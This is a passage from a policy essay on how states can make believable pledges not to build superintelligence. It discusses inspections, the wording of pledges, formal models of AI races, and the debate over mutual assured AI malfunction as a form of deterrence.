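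Inspections are the best of these steps because they could expose the work a stalling state most wants to hide. They work better alongside a public list of computing sites, since any undeclared site is then evidence of bad faith, even before anyone knows what it is used for. The list also leaves the sites open to attack, which a state planning to race would be reluctant to accept.

Rivals will also judge what the state does when it is not trying to prove anything. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests looking beyond explicit commitments, which everyone would like to make without giving anything up, to the signals an organisation gives off in its ordinary work. For a state, those signals include its chip orders, its research budget and its laboratories' job advertisements. Foreign analysts will notice if the state promises not to build superintelligence while its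 defence ministry recruits people to automate AI research.

### How the wording affects suspicion

A pledge with a condition for lifting it looks more like a stalling tactic if the pledging state decides when the condition is met. A state that is behind could spend three years catching up, have its own institute announce that superintelligence can be reliably controlled, and then race ahead. Giving the rival seats on the certifying board largely removes this suspicion, because the lagging state could no longer choose when the pledge ends. A fixed expiry date looks more suspicious than a lifting condition, especially if it falls around the time the lagging state expects to catch up.

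A reciprocity condition is harder to defend because a stalling government and a sincere but frightened one would both say "we will stop if you stop." The rival therefore learns very little from the condition alone. The state can reduce the suspicion by acting first, for example by admitting inspectors for six months before it asks the rival for anything.

Unconditional wording rules out the suspicion that the state plans to resume once it has caught up, but it does not show that the state has stopped. It shows almost nothing about a country with no prospect of building superintelligence. Iceland, for example, would make the same promise whether or not it was sincere, as in the last row of the table of beliefs. An Icelandic pledge also would not reduce what China loses if the United States cheats. A pledge from the Netherlands would be more informative if the Dutch also promised not to supply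 chipmaking machines for foreign superintelligence projects, because ASML would lose sales.

Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a pledge as sincere if it arrives together with new restrictions on its own AI industry. The reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that a leader should keep its pledge separate from demands for chip controls. That is a real sacrifice, since chip controls also make secret projects harder. One compromise is to allow sales to sites that inspectors can visit. On the day it makes the pledge, a leading state could say:

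> We have stopped every project that could lead to a prohibited system, and our law now forbids anyone here to restart one. Today we are publishing a list of our large computing sites. Inspectors from [rival] may visit any of them, and any site they think we have left out. We ask [rival] for nothing during the first six months. If it then makes the same promise and admits inspectors, we will let it buy chips for the sites the inspectors can visit. Nothing in this pledge stops [rival] from catching up with us below the limit.

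Restricting the offer to inspected sites will still annoy a government that considers all export controls hostile. But it would be much harder to call this statement an attempt to preserve a lead, because the leader would be helping its rival catch up.

### What models of AI races add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a randomly chosen ability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety, builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how able any team is, the chance of disaster is:

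1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*

The table gives the results for μ = 1, using this formula and a second one for teams that know everyone's ability.

| Race | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | Chance if everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity of 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity of 1 | 80% | 83% |

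In this model, the race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other. Surprisingly, it is more dangerous when they know about each other's progress, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay in front. But the teams in the model have no way to agree to stop, or to see whether another team has stopped, so this result may not count against openness about computing sites under a pledge.

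Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which competitors can slow down and react to each other. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new abilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

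The two results suggest that a pledging state should be open about whether it is keeping the promise but more careful about revealing how close its best models are to the limit. Inspectors could confirm that a laboratory has no prohibited project without publishing the laboratory's latest test scores.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that how much trust matters depends on the level of risk. The firms always race when risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A believable pledge is most useful in this middle range, where it could move both sides from racing to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that maximise profit, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

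The assumption that everyone shares the risk matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that developers who ignore safety move faster and that a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's gains. If only the careless developer loses, a rival has much less reason to care whether anyone else is careful. That assumption fits a company that ruins its own product better than it fits an uncontrolled superintelligence.

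Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines what happens when only one laboratory holds back. In the main example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If just one laboratory adopts that limit, the others slow down only part of the way. These figures rest on assumptions about a scenario rather than on measurements, but they are discouraging for those who pledge in order to stall as well as for those who pledge sincerely, because a fake pledge gains little time if rivals barely slow down in response.

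*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race where unsafe development was faster. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose it, which suggests that a laggard's pledge needs closer checking than a leader's, even if the laggard pledged sincerely. Players also took account of what their opponent had just done, which suggests that visible restraint could encourage restraint in return. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in an experiment.

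### Deterrence as a substitute for trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a deterrence plan that relies on threats of sabotage rather than trust. They argue that a country with the only superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would go as far as physically attacking data centres to prevent that. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

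Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was for peaceful purposes. They also doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. In the belief model, the threat of sabotage reduces *L*, because a rival that can wreck a secret project loses less by having believed the pledge.

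This works only if the rival finds the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes. Secret stalling is the hardest kind to observe, since AI-led research can look like ordinary computing from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, and that inspections could gradually supplement spying. Their answer applies better to large training runs than to research on making training cheaper.

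Critics also complain that nobody knows which act would trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where the line is much clearer. Hendrycks and Khoja name one line, fully autonomous AI research, and argue that some ambiguity is useful. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But unlike a power cut, the moment when people stop directing AI research is not obvious to everyone.

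It is also unclear how much the threat would deter a determined government. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a state whose project is sabotaged ends up in roughly the same position as if it had stopped voluntarily. If so, a stalling government has little to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. This is probably their best answer to the stalling objection, because a stalling government would find it much harder to explain a fortified data centre than to repeat what a sincere government says.

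Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, thinks the threat is neither credible nor safe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that each would be tempted to start a war based on poor intelligence. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify an attack. That expectation could be wrong if recursive self-improvement speeds up as quickly as some forecasters now expect.

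Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but accepts that promises alone would not overcome their distrust. He also wants the United States to keep up in AI and make its systems harder to destroy, partly by hiding and dispersing them. Hidden data centres would protect the country from sabotage but make a pledge not to build superintelligence much harder to check.

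A pledging state cannot fully satisfy both Mazarr and its suspicious rivals. It should protect its models from theft and its other infrastructure from attack, but leave its large data centres where foreign governments can see them. The pledge would also help define the missing red line, because a state that publishes a definition of what it will not build tells its rivals what to look for. Rivals might still misread the evidence and attack an innocent site, so the state should agree with them in advance that they will request an inspection before doing anything else.
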